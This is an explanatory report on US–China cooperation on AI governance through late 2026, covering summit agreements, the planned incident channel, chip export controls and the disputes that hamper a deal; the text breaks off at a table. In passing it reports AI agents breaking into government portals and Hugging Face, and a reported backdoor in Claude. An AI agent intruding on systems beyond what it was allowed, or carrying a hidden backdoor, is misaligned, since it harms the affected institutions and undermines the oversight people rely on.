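# US–China cooperation on AI governance: obstacles, precedents and whether it requires political change in China

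## What the two countries have agreed on AI so far

The presidents of the United States and China first formally discussed AI governance in November 2023, and their officials have since held at least two rounds of talks. The leaders have agreed in writing that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the governments have promised to set up a channel for AI incidents. The two countries then reached an oral understanding on AI in other military operations in November 2026. None of these agreements limits what AI either country may build.

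Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. American and Chinese companies build most of these systems, so any international limit on them depends on both governments. The European Union or Brazil can regulate the AI products sold in its own market, but neither can stop a company in California or Hangzhou from training a more dangerous model. If only one of the two big producers accepted a limit, the other would carry on, and the country that stopped would give up its lead, or its chance of catching up, for little gain in safety. A limit accepted by both would cover most of the field, and the two countries would have the influence to press others to accept it.

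The two governments also share fears about AI, including biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. They now worry about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision, after agents from the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal and several US government pages. Both governments are also concerned about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

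The official texts can be confusing because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that would far exceed humans in nearly every field, while the administration of President Donald Trump uses "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI in general. Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. An "SI incident" in a White House text therefore means an AI incident.

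### From talks to binding limits

Agreements between rivals differ in how much each side must give up and how much harm cheating can do. Talks require governments to give up the least, because officials meet only to explain their concerns, and either government can stop attending if it dislikes the discussion.

A confidence-building measure requires a little more, because a government has to tell its rival something, sometimes at an awkward moment. It lowers the risk that one side misreads the other, without limiting either side's forces or technology. Hotlines are the standard example, and advance notice of missile tests is another. If the rival fails to call when it should, the other government gets no warning, but it would have had none without the agreement either.

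Cooperating on testing is harder. Developers test frontier models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone design a pathogen or break into a network. The two governments could compare their methods, agree on common tests, or run tests together. But a good test for a dangerous ability comes close to describing that ability, and a rival can learn from detailed results how strong the model is.

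Binding limits are the hardest kind of agreement. They are arms control in the usual sense, restricting what states may build, test, hold or use. For AI, a limit might cap the compute, meaning chips and processing, used to train a single system. A government that complies gives up something it wants and may fall permanently behind if the other side cheats. The parties therefore need verification, or ways to check each other's compliance. Some checks, which arms controllers call national technical means, work from outside the other country's territory, using satellites, seismometers and intercepted signals. Others require admitting foreign inspectors for on-site inspections.

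States can take more than one of these steps at a time. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, and less than two months later they and Britain signed a ban on most kinds of nuclear test.

Declarations of principle are hard to place on this scale. "Humans will decide on the use of nuclear weapons" is worded as a limit, but if nobody defines the terms or can check compliance, signing it commits a government to little more than holding talks does. The United States and China have so far held talks, agreed on one confidence-building measure that remains largely unimplemented, and made two declarations of this kind. They have also discussed sharing testing practices in the future.

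### What "political change" can mean

Some writers on this subject think limited agreements with the present Chinese government are worth having now. Others want binding limits with inspections, and a third group wants the United States to build a larger lead before it bargains. A fourth group holds that China must change politically before any serious agreement can work. "Political change" can mean three very different things, and much of the argument goes wrong because people switch between them.

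Political change in China can mean a more open policy under the same party. The Chinese Communist Party would stay in power, perhaps with the same leaders, but might let foreign inspectors into data centers or allow Chinese laboratories to publish their safety test results. It can also mean a change of leadership, in which Xi Jinping's successor may or may not govern differently. Finally, it can mean the end of the one-party rule in place since 1949. "Regime change" refers only to the end of Communist Party rule.

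China has changed its leaders and policies without changing its political system. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, the country got new leaders and, from 1978, a much more open economic policy, while the party kept its monopoly on power. The system also stayed the same when Xi took over the party in 2012. If a limit on AI needs foreign inspectors, China would have to adopt a policy of admitting them, but that alone does not establish that it would need another leader, let alone another form of government.

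### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

President Joe Biden and Xi met on November 15, 2023, in Woodside, California. The White House wrote afterwards that the two had affirmed "the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through talks between their governments. China's account also listed government talks on AI among the results. Each government put the commitment in its own readout (the summary it publishes after a meeting), and the two did not sign a joint text. Later written commitments have taken much the same form.

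The talks took place six months later, in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and produced no joint statement. The American side called them candid and constructive and said it had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese side objected to American restrictions on China's technology sector.

The choice of delegates reveals more about the talks than the public statements do. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the US delegation, which included officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. China's science and industry ministries, state planning commission and internet regulator attended in supporting roles. In Geopolitechs' reading, Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw the talks as part of a steadier relationship, much like the earlier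 climate talks. If that is right, the AI talks are vulnerable, because a government that values talks as a sign of good relations has a motive to suspend them when relations worsen, as China did with the climate talks in August 2022.

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. According to the White House readout, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that both countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's readout included the same commitment on nuclear weapons, which remains the most specific commitment on AI and weapons that both governments have put in writing.

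The sentence is also narrow, covering only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. It leaves out earlier steps such as reading radar data, judging whether an attack is under way, or proposing targets, so a president who acts on a machine's false warning has still made a human decision. Researchers at the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing consider a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic. They want the two sides to identify specific risks and look for red lines that both can accept. The Lima text contains no list of such risks or red lines and no way to check compliance.

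### Beijing, May 2026

The two countries did not hold a second round of talks after Geneva, either under Biden or in Trump's first year back in office. The subject came up again during Trump's state visit to China on May 13–15, 2026, the first by an American president in nine years. Only one side has put on record what the two leaders decided about AI.

On May 19 Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two heads of state had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue". The Chinese government posted Xinhua's report of the statement, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), on the website of the State Council, its cabinet. The White House's summary of the same visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It includes 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a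 year in farm purchases, and two new boards for trade and investment.

The White House may have omitted this because it thought the dialogue minor, or because it preferred not to advertise talks on a technology whose development it describes as a race. The Chinese account proved accurate when the talks took place four months later.

Chinese scholars attached more importance to the decision than the White House did. In a note on the visit, Fudan University (2026) credited the decision with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, also called it significant. But in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had held no official AI dialogue for more than two years, given how fast the technology was moving and how many incidents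 there had been. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists hosted at Stanford University, DigiChina's editors wrote of the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels. Their caution seems fairer, since the decision was only to hold a meeting.

In *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expected the visit to be the first of four meetings between Trump and Xi that year.

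### Washington, September 2026

The talks resumed in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. On Sunday, September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The negotiators kept American export controls on chips out of the discussion. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

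A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce later called this the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only within that mechanism, since the Geneva talks came earlier. In 2024 security officials and diplomats had led for the United States; this time the treasury secretary did, at the eighth round of talks about tariffs and investment. The arrangement has some advantages, since the trade negotiators meet often and both presidents care about the outcome. But a dispute over tariffs can now disrupt talks on AI safety, and vice versa, and neither a treasury nor a commerce ministry is the obvious home for people who test AI models.

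Before the summit, Trump wrote that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. Xi, by contrast, said at the White House that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control", as AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

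On Friday, September 25, the White House published the outcome in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduced the lines on AI. According to the fact sheet, the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which officials would discuss the technology's dangers and advantages, with the next round due by November 2026. They had also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

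Beijing confirmed the substance a day later. Both governments said on Saturday that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese and American versions are not the same text in two languages:

- **The name.** The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". China's statement of September 26, as the Express Tribune reported it, called the body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and according to Reuters Beijing went no further than to say that it valued Washington's use of the other term.
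- **The purpose.** The American text has an exchange of views on risks and benefits. In China's readout of the talks Xi offered to continue the dialogue and to work jointly against the misuse and abuse of AI, as Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reported.

The difference in name is harmless, and the difference in purpose is small, but the latter gives each side room to say later that the other has departed from what they agreed. Jointly preventing misuse would require the two governments to take action beyond exchanging views.

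The channel is a confidence-building measure, a line on which one government would alert the other to a serious AI accident or attack. So far the two governments have only promised to build it. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would have to tell the other. Those two questions make up most of the channel's design. Still, the announcement came five days after Bessent's proposal, which is quick for two governments that had gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

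### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on November 19, in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In a speech on November 10, Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have been a first step toward shared testing practices, but press accounts of the meeting do not report one.

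They contain three other things, and each has a different source.

China and the United States pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to a Chinese readout cited in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, a Bloomberg report of November 20. The United States had not yet published its own account at that point. Xinhua, China's state news agency, also quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as reproduced in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's sentence is about AI in general and does not mention the military.

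The military part comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on November 20, after returning to Washington, that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

There is no text of the agreement, so Bessent's statements are the only account of it, and they are not quite consistent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first rule would cover a drone that picks its own target or a system that shoots down incoming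 missiles faster than any person could react. The second covers only the launch of a major operation, which no government is likely to hand to a machine anyway, so a general could approve an operation and leave every later decision to software.

"Involved" is vague as well. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster and act before an adversary can. He said that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The rule would then be satisfied because a human was involved, even though the machine had made the decision. Nine days after the meeting, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the understanding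 would work or how anyone would monitor it.

Trump and Xi probably did agree on human control in some form. Bessent sat beside Trump at the start of the meeting, China had already accepted the narrower nuclear version in Lima, and "human control" is Xi's own phrase. But the Shenzhen understanding, though broader than the Lima one, is less binding, because there is no agreed sentence that a later American president could show a Chinese counterpart or that anyone could cite when complaining of a breach.

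The third item is an agreement on guardrails that Trump described to reporters at the White House on November 20. He said that SI might be "too super" and that he and Xi had agreed "to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details on what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), an NPR report. In September Trump had been reluctant to add any guardrails. In the same week as his White House remarks, he had told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

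The two positions can be reconciled if Trump objects to international bodies but not to a private bargain between two leaders. That reading would fit both his phrase "the two of us" and his administration's conduct at the United Nations. But a remark at a press conference is weak evidence of a change of policy, and until somebody writes the guardrails down, they count as a subject of talks rather than an agreement.

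### The November round and the Miami summit

The September fact sheet promised another exchange by November 2026. Whether it took place depends on whether the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen counts. No report of a separate working session had appeared by early December. The Korea Times had already interpreted the promise as a reference to the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent's speech supports this reading, since he presented the meeting as the occasion for advancing the dialogue. If so, both governments can say that they met the deadline. But the presidents had only an afternoon, which also had to cover trade, chips and drug control, and their conversation is a poor substitute for a full day of talks between experts in testing AI models.

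On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja reported that the details of the incident channel would be settled in the coming days. Nine days later, there was still no public description of how either side would use the channel.

As of early December 2026, the next occasion for Trump and Xi to discuss AI is the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies, which Trump will host at his Doral resort in Miami in mid-December. The two leaders confirmed in September that they would meet there, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who say American officials had pared down the rest of the summit's agenda so that it could serve as a backdrop for that meeting. That leaves time for AI, but the two presidents may not use it, because Washington tightened its chip controls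 three days before the Shenzhen meeting and China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures.

### What each country has joined

The two governments have also had to decide whether to support several multilateral AI texts and bodies, none of which limits what a member may build. Summit declarations are political promises, and UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations to members. A country's signature therefore shows little more than its willingness to endorse a text publicly.

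Until the end of 2024, the United States joined nearly all the civilian and military texts, while China joined the civilian ones and mostly stayed out of the military ones. Since Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States has turned away from the civilian texts as well, so China has now joined more of them than the United States has.

Most of the military texts come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. China endorsed the first text, in The Hague, but declined the second, in Seoul in September 2024. The Seoul text called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Xi and Biden agreed on much the same principle in Lima two months later, so China's government evidently found it acceptable. Perhaps it disliked other parts of the Seoul text, or preferred to settle such matters with the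 United States alone.

In 2024 the United States and China took the rare step of co-sponsoring each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies without a vote: a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss AI governance. The American position had hardened by February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

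China has meanwhile built its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the World AI Conference there in July 2025, where he said countries should form a global governance framework with "broad consensus as soon as possible". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, quotes the speech as an encouraging sign in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A skeptic would call WAICO a bid for influence among developing countries, and both views could be right. But WAICO does not include the United States, so it cannot limit frontier AI, whatever China's motives.

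| Text or body | United States | China | What it asks of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Keep discussing frontier risks and build a shared scientific understanding of them |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Declined | Signed | Support principles for open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Use military AI responsibly and keep talking about it |
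| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | Wrote it | Not endorsed | Follow a list of good practices, such as legal review, testing and senior oversight |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Apply principles for military AI, including human control over nuclear use |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Put the earlier principles into practice |
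| UN General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Led it | Co-sponsored | Recommendation only: promote safe AI for development |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Led it | Recommendation only: help poorer countries to gain AI skills and access |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Joined the 2025 consensus, then voted against the members in 2026 | Supports | Nothing; the experts write assessments |
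| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Joined the 2025 consensus; opposes global regulation | Supports | Nothing beyond discussion for those who attend |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), Shanghai | Not a member | Founder | As China proposed it, cooperation on development, skills and governance, with no limit on members' systems |

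## Why Washington and Beijing find agreement hard

The United States and China both say that AI must stay under human control, but each expects to lose more than the other from a serious limit on it. China trails in advanced chips, so a limit now could keep it in second place. The United States may lead by only months, and a limit could shrink that lead. These two worries underlie much of the disagreement over AI, though Taiwan, trade and American domestic politics add to it.

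### Export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The official reason is China's military modernization, according to *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls. The same chip can train a chatbot or a system that picks out targets, so Washington cannot easily sell these chips to Chinese companies while keeping them from the People's Liberation Army. At least seven university laboratories that support China's armed forces have tried to obtain Nvidia's advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

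Beijing regards the US chip controls as an attempt to hold back its economy. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) that the controls upset Chinese officials more than practically anything else, except perhaps Taiwan.

American policy has changed direction. In December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a strong chip but not the company's best. In January the bureau began reviewing applications for it case by case, according to *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Chinese companies then ordered few of them. TechRadar reported that Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips.

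On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centers. Companies that could not buy the chips had still been able to rent them in Malaysia or Thailand. Overseas data centers that supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China must now obtain American licenses within 90 days, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*, a compilation of news reports. Exporters also need a license to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of the chips being passed on to China. The rule exempts computing for content recommendation, and Chinese companies may still rent chips inside the United States.

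The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centers abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. If the forecast is about right, the rule threatens a large part of China's supply, but only if the department enforces it thoroughly.

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's term for applying American law to companies in other countries. The term is accurate here, since the rule restricts whom a Malaysian data center may serve, but Washington considers that restriction a fair condition for using American chips.

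### The four red lines

Xi had put the grievance about technology into a longer list when he met Biden in Lima in November 2024. He named four "red lines" that the United States must not challenge, according to the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs:

- the Taiwan question
- democracy and human rights
- China's "path and system"
- China's right to development

Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, interpreted the list as Xi's attempt to set the terms for Trump's second administration. But the ministry dates the four lines to Xi's meeting with Biden in Bali in 2022, so Xi did not invent them for Trump, though he may have repeated them with Trump in mind.

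The two lines that matter most for AI are the right to development and China's "path and system". The Lima readout warns that neither country should deprive the other of the right to development in order to stay ahead, which is what Beijing thinks the chip controls do. "Path and system" means rule by the Communist Party, so an American demand to end one-party rule as a condition of an AI agreement would openly cross that line. A demand for foreign inspectors would not obviously cross it, but the wording is loose enough for Beijing to claim that it did.

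Crossing a red line has not always ended talks. Beijing says the United States has been violating China's right to development for years, yet Xi has met Trump three times in 2026. The red lines are better evidence of what China will refuse to negotiate than of when it will leave talks.

### Fear of containment and the demand for an equal say

Washington has used national security to justify blacklists and chip controls, and Chinese officials suspect it will use AI safety next. Before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned that safety discussions could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise, according to *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a column by Bloomberg's Catherine Thorbecke in The Korea Times.

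On September 12, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called in an essay for slower development of frontier AI, which he said would eventually require cooperation with China. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in the same essay he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on chip sales. His position is consistent if the aim is to gain time for safety without handing the lead to an autocracy. To Beijing, it looks like a request to slow down while China is already behind, made by someone who also wants to deny it the means of catching up.

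Guo replied on September 14 that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said that China had "already rejected" a slowdown. Guo's sentence does not quite support that, because it criticizes the essay's tone and the rivalry behind it without mentioning the speed of development. But Beijing has not offered to slow down either, and such an offer would be surprising while the chip controls are in place.

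Yuyuan Tantian has also said that before substantive talks can happen, the United States must show that its safety rules bind its own companies. The demand is reasonable, since the US government opposes most such rules, but it also suits Beijing because it requires Washington to act first.

China also wants to help write whatever rules emerge. Xi called his July 2026 speech in Shanghai "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). In the speech, he objected to placing one country's security above that of others. A month earlier, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI "is not the exclusive domain of major countries", as quoted in Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).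 That principle is in tension with a private deal between the two largest AI powers, the only kind of agreement Trump seems willing to consider.

Beijing has weakened its case for an equal say by not specifying what it wants. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua three weeks before the September summit, pointed out that China had asked for substantive technical talks without publishing an agenda or specific objectives. Many of the proposed agenda items therefore came from the United States.

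### Staying ahead

Trump describes AI as a contest with a single winner. In September he said the United States was ahead of China and he meant to keep it ahead, because "whoever wins AI, wins", as quoted in Mint's *Trump and Xi may not resolve their AI rivalry*. He has argued that regulation could let China overtake the United States, and on September 14 he said the country needed only a strong president and called AI executives' appeals for regulation a "hoax". A limit shared with China would therefore need the support of a president who does not want one at home. Sacks adds that the United States could not check whether China complied.

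Estimates of the American lead differ. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) collects several. In 2025 Sacks put China three to six months behind. Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department judged that one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier. In August Clement Delangue, chief executive of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said he would not be surprised if Chinese developers began to dominate the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027. These estimates do not show a trend, because the first is a general guess, the second measures one model, and the third is a forecast from a businessman whose platform depends on the kind of open models that China releases.

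The size of the US lead matters because a six-month pause could erase a six-month lead. Some Americans conclude that Washington should tighten the controls and negotiate later with a larger lead. But a narrow lead could also make agreement easier, since the United States would have less to protect and China would lose less by stopping where it is.

Bessent said in November that American laboratories must preserve their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. Some Chinese officials make the same defensive argument about the United States.

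### Copying, cyberattacks and military use

American officials also think that China is taking the lead from the United States by copying its models through a method called distillation. A developer sends a very large number of questions to a strong model and trains its own smaller model to give similar answers. The smaller model picks up much of the stronger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

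In April 2026 the White House accused China of stealing intellectual property from American AI laboratories "on an industrial scale", according to Zhou's *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims* (2026). Guo called the claims "utterly groundless", Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reported. In September the US government accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba's AI unit, of malicious distillation. Law enforcement officials said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The word "likely" suggests that the officials were inferring Beijing's awareness, and awareness is a weaker charge than ordering the copying.

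The dispute intensified when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that almost matched its leading American rivals. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards. A settlement would need a shared definition of improper distillation and a way to gather evidence. The best evidence is probably in the usage records of American companies, which have commercial reasons to keep them private. The dispute also makes cooperation on testing harder, because a government that thinks its rival is copying its models will be reluctant to describe in detail what those models can do.

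Each side also accuses the other over cyberattacks. American officials have pointed to reports that attackers used Chinese AI tools. Chen Yixin, the head of China's spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, warned in September that people could use models from Anthropic and OpenAI to exploit weaknesses in China's critical infrastructure. China's national vulnerability database has reported what it describes as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned the model internally. Both governments fear the same kind of attack, which gives them a reason to seek an agreement, but their intelligence services have a use for tools that find weaknesses in foreign networks, and neither government is likely to give those tools up.

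Agreement on military AI is difficult for much the same reason. If one country's AI system interfered with the other's nuclear command network or launched a cyberattack, the affected government might have only minutes to decide whether this was deliberate. Both countries would be safer if they knew which decisions the other leaves to machines. But commanders gain an advantage by keeping this secret and by acting faster than the enemy.

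### Which risks each government puts first

Washington's public documents put misuse and national security first. According to Xiao, the executive order and presidential memorandum that Trump issued in June 2026 concentrate on cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, military applications and malicious use. The heads of American AI companies worry more than Trump has about loss of control, meaning that people could no longer stop or correct an AI system. Trump dismissed Amodei's warnings of an existential threat in September, although he sounded warier after Shenzhen.

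Chen, China's minister of state security, put threats to social stability first in his September 13 essay. He began with deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare", placed cyberthreats second, and did not mention human extinction, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). He also wrote of threats to "political and ideological security", which in Chinese official usage includes the security of the party's rule. Someone in his post can be expected to focus on threats to the state, so the essay does not establish the whole government's priorities.

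Xi's own emphasis is somewhat different. He devoted one of the four parts of his July speech to AI safety, and asked for early warning systems, emergency response and the prevention of malicious use, as well as human control. He also wanted AI to be "secure and controllable". That phrase is ambiguous because Chinese regulators have long used it for technology that the state can supervise and foreigners cannot cut off. Xi may fear that AI will escape human control, or that it will escape the party's, and his public words are compatible with both.

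Concordia AI, a research group that studies AI safety in China, found a shift in the same direction in its 2026 annual report, which Thorbecke's column summarizes. Earlier Chinese regulation mostly covered what AI systems could say, but as agents have spread, officials have become more concerned with what the systems can do. The group also found that monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Yet only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results with any release in the past year.

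The papers show that more Chinese researchers are working on the problem, though part of the rise may reflect the growth of AI research. The figure for developers is a better measure of practice, and it is low. Five companies reported results, and a company was counted even if it did so with only one release.

Washington and Beijing both put misuse ahead of loss of control in their official statements, which places them closer to each other than Washington is to the American laboratories. Xiao thinks that preventing misuse by criminals and terrorists is the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. That seems right for pathogens and power grids, but less true of "misuse" that consists of speech. The two governments could work together against deepfake fraud, but the Communist Party also treats organized criticism of its rule as a threat to stability, and no American government could openly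 help to suppress that criticism.

### How one dispute spills into another

In early September Xiao advised both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Ten weeks later, in November, Washington issued a new chip rule just before a dialogue. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Bessent's Treasury also leads the AI talks, so it was asking China to cooperate on testing while helping to draft the restrictions.

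Bessent does not regard this as a contradiction. In a speech six days before the rule came out, he said the two countries had to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But his administration is divided over how much competition it wants. On the day the rule came out, Trump said one camp wanted friendly relations with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable, according to HeadTopics. He then lobbied Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, a leading supporter of chip sales to China, who had resigned as chief executive days before the rule. These divisions would make it hard for a Chinese negotiator to tell which American policy an AI agreement was supposed to fit.

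The rule did not stop the Shenzhen meeting, and China's response has been restrained so far. The two countries' trade truce rests partly on a tacit bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing. Beijing could have retaliated by letting its suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports lapse on November 27, but it extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, when other parts of the truce also expire, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce but retained "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American move went further.

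Democrats gained in the midterm elections and have signaled that they will press for stricter chip controls once the new Congress sits in January, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. An American investigation into Chinese overcapacity could also lead to new tariffs. The AI talks are part of the trade talks, so either step could push AI off the agenda. Thorbecke argues that the two governments should keep AI safety separate from the economic contest and never trade it for tariff relief or chips. Her advice is sound for an incident channel, which requires little of either side. It would be harder to follow for a limit on compute, because the negotiation would be about chips.

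Disputes over Taiwan can halt talks on other subjects. China broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. In Shenzhen, Xi asked the United States to avoid major disruptions over Taiwan, and Trump said that his country did not support Taiwanese independence, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That eased tensions for the time being, but the two governments would most need a hotline for AI incidents during a crisis over Taiwan, when a cyberattack by a runaway agent would look most like the start of a war. Beijing's past practice suggests that it might suspend contact during such a crisis.

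Even a working hotline would connect people who may not know the answer. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and specialized safety groups have most of the knowledge about frontier AI, while governments have the authority to act in a crisis. An official who got a call about a runaway agent would first have to phone the company that built it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, an openly available model from Z.ai helped contain the attack, by Xiao's account. Two months later, Washington accused Z.ai of distillation. Chinese and American researchers also have fewer chances to meet than before, and Xiao wants to protect them from travel difficulties or political trouble for taking part in technical discussions.

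### Which obstacles come from China's political system

If most of these obstacles came from one-party rule, an agreement might have to wait until one-party rule ended. The table groups the obstacles by apparent cause.

| Obstacle | Main cause | Would it remain between any two rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of falling behind | Rivalry over a technology with military and economic value | Yes |
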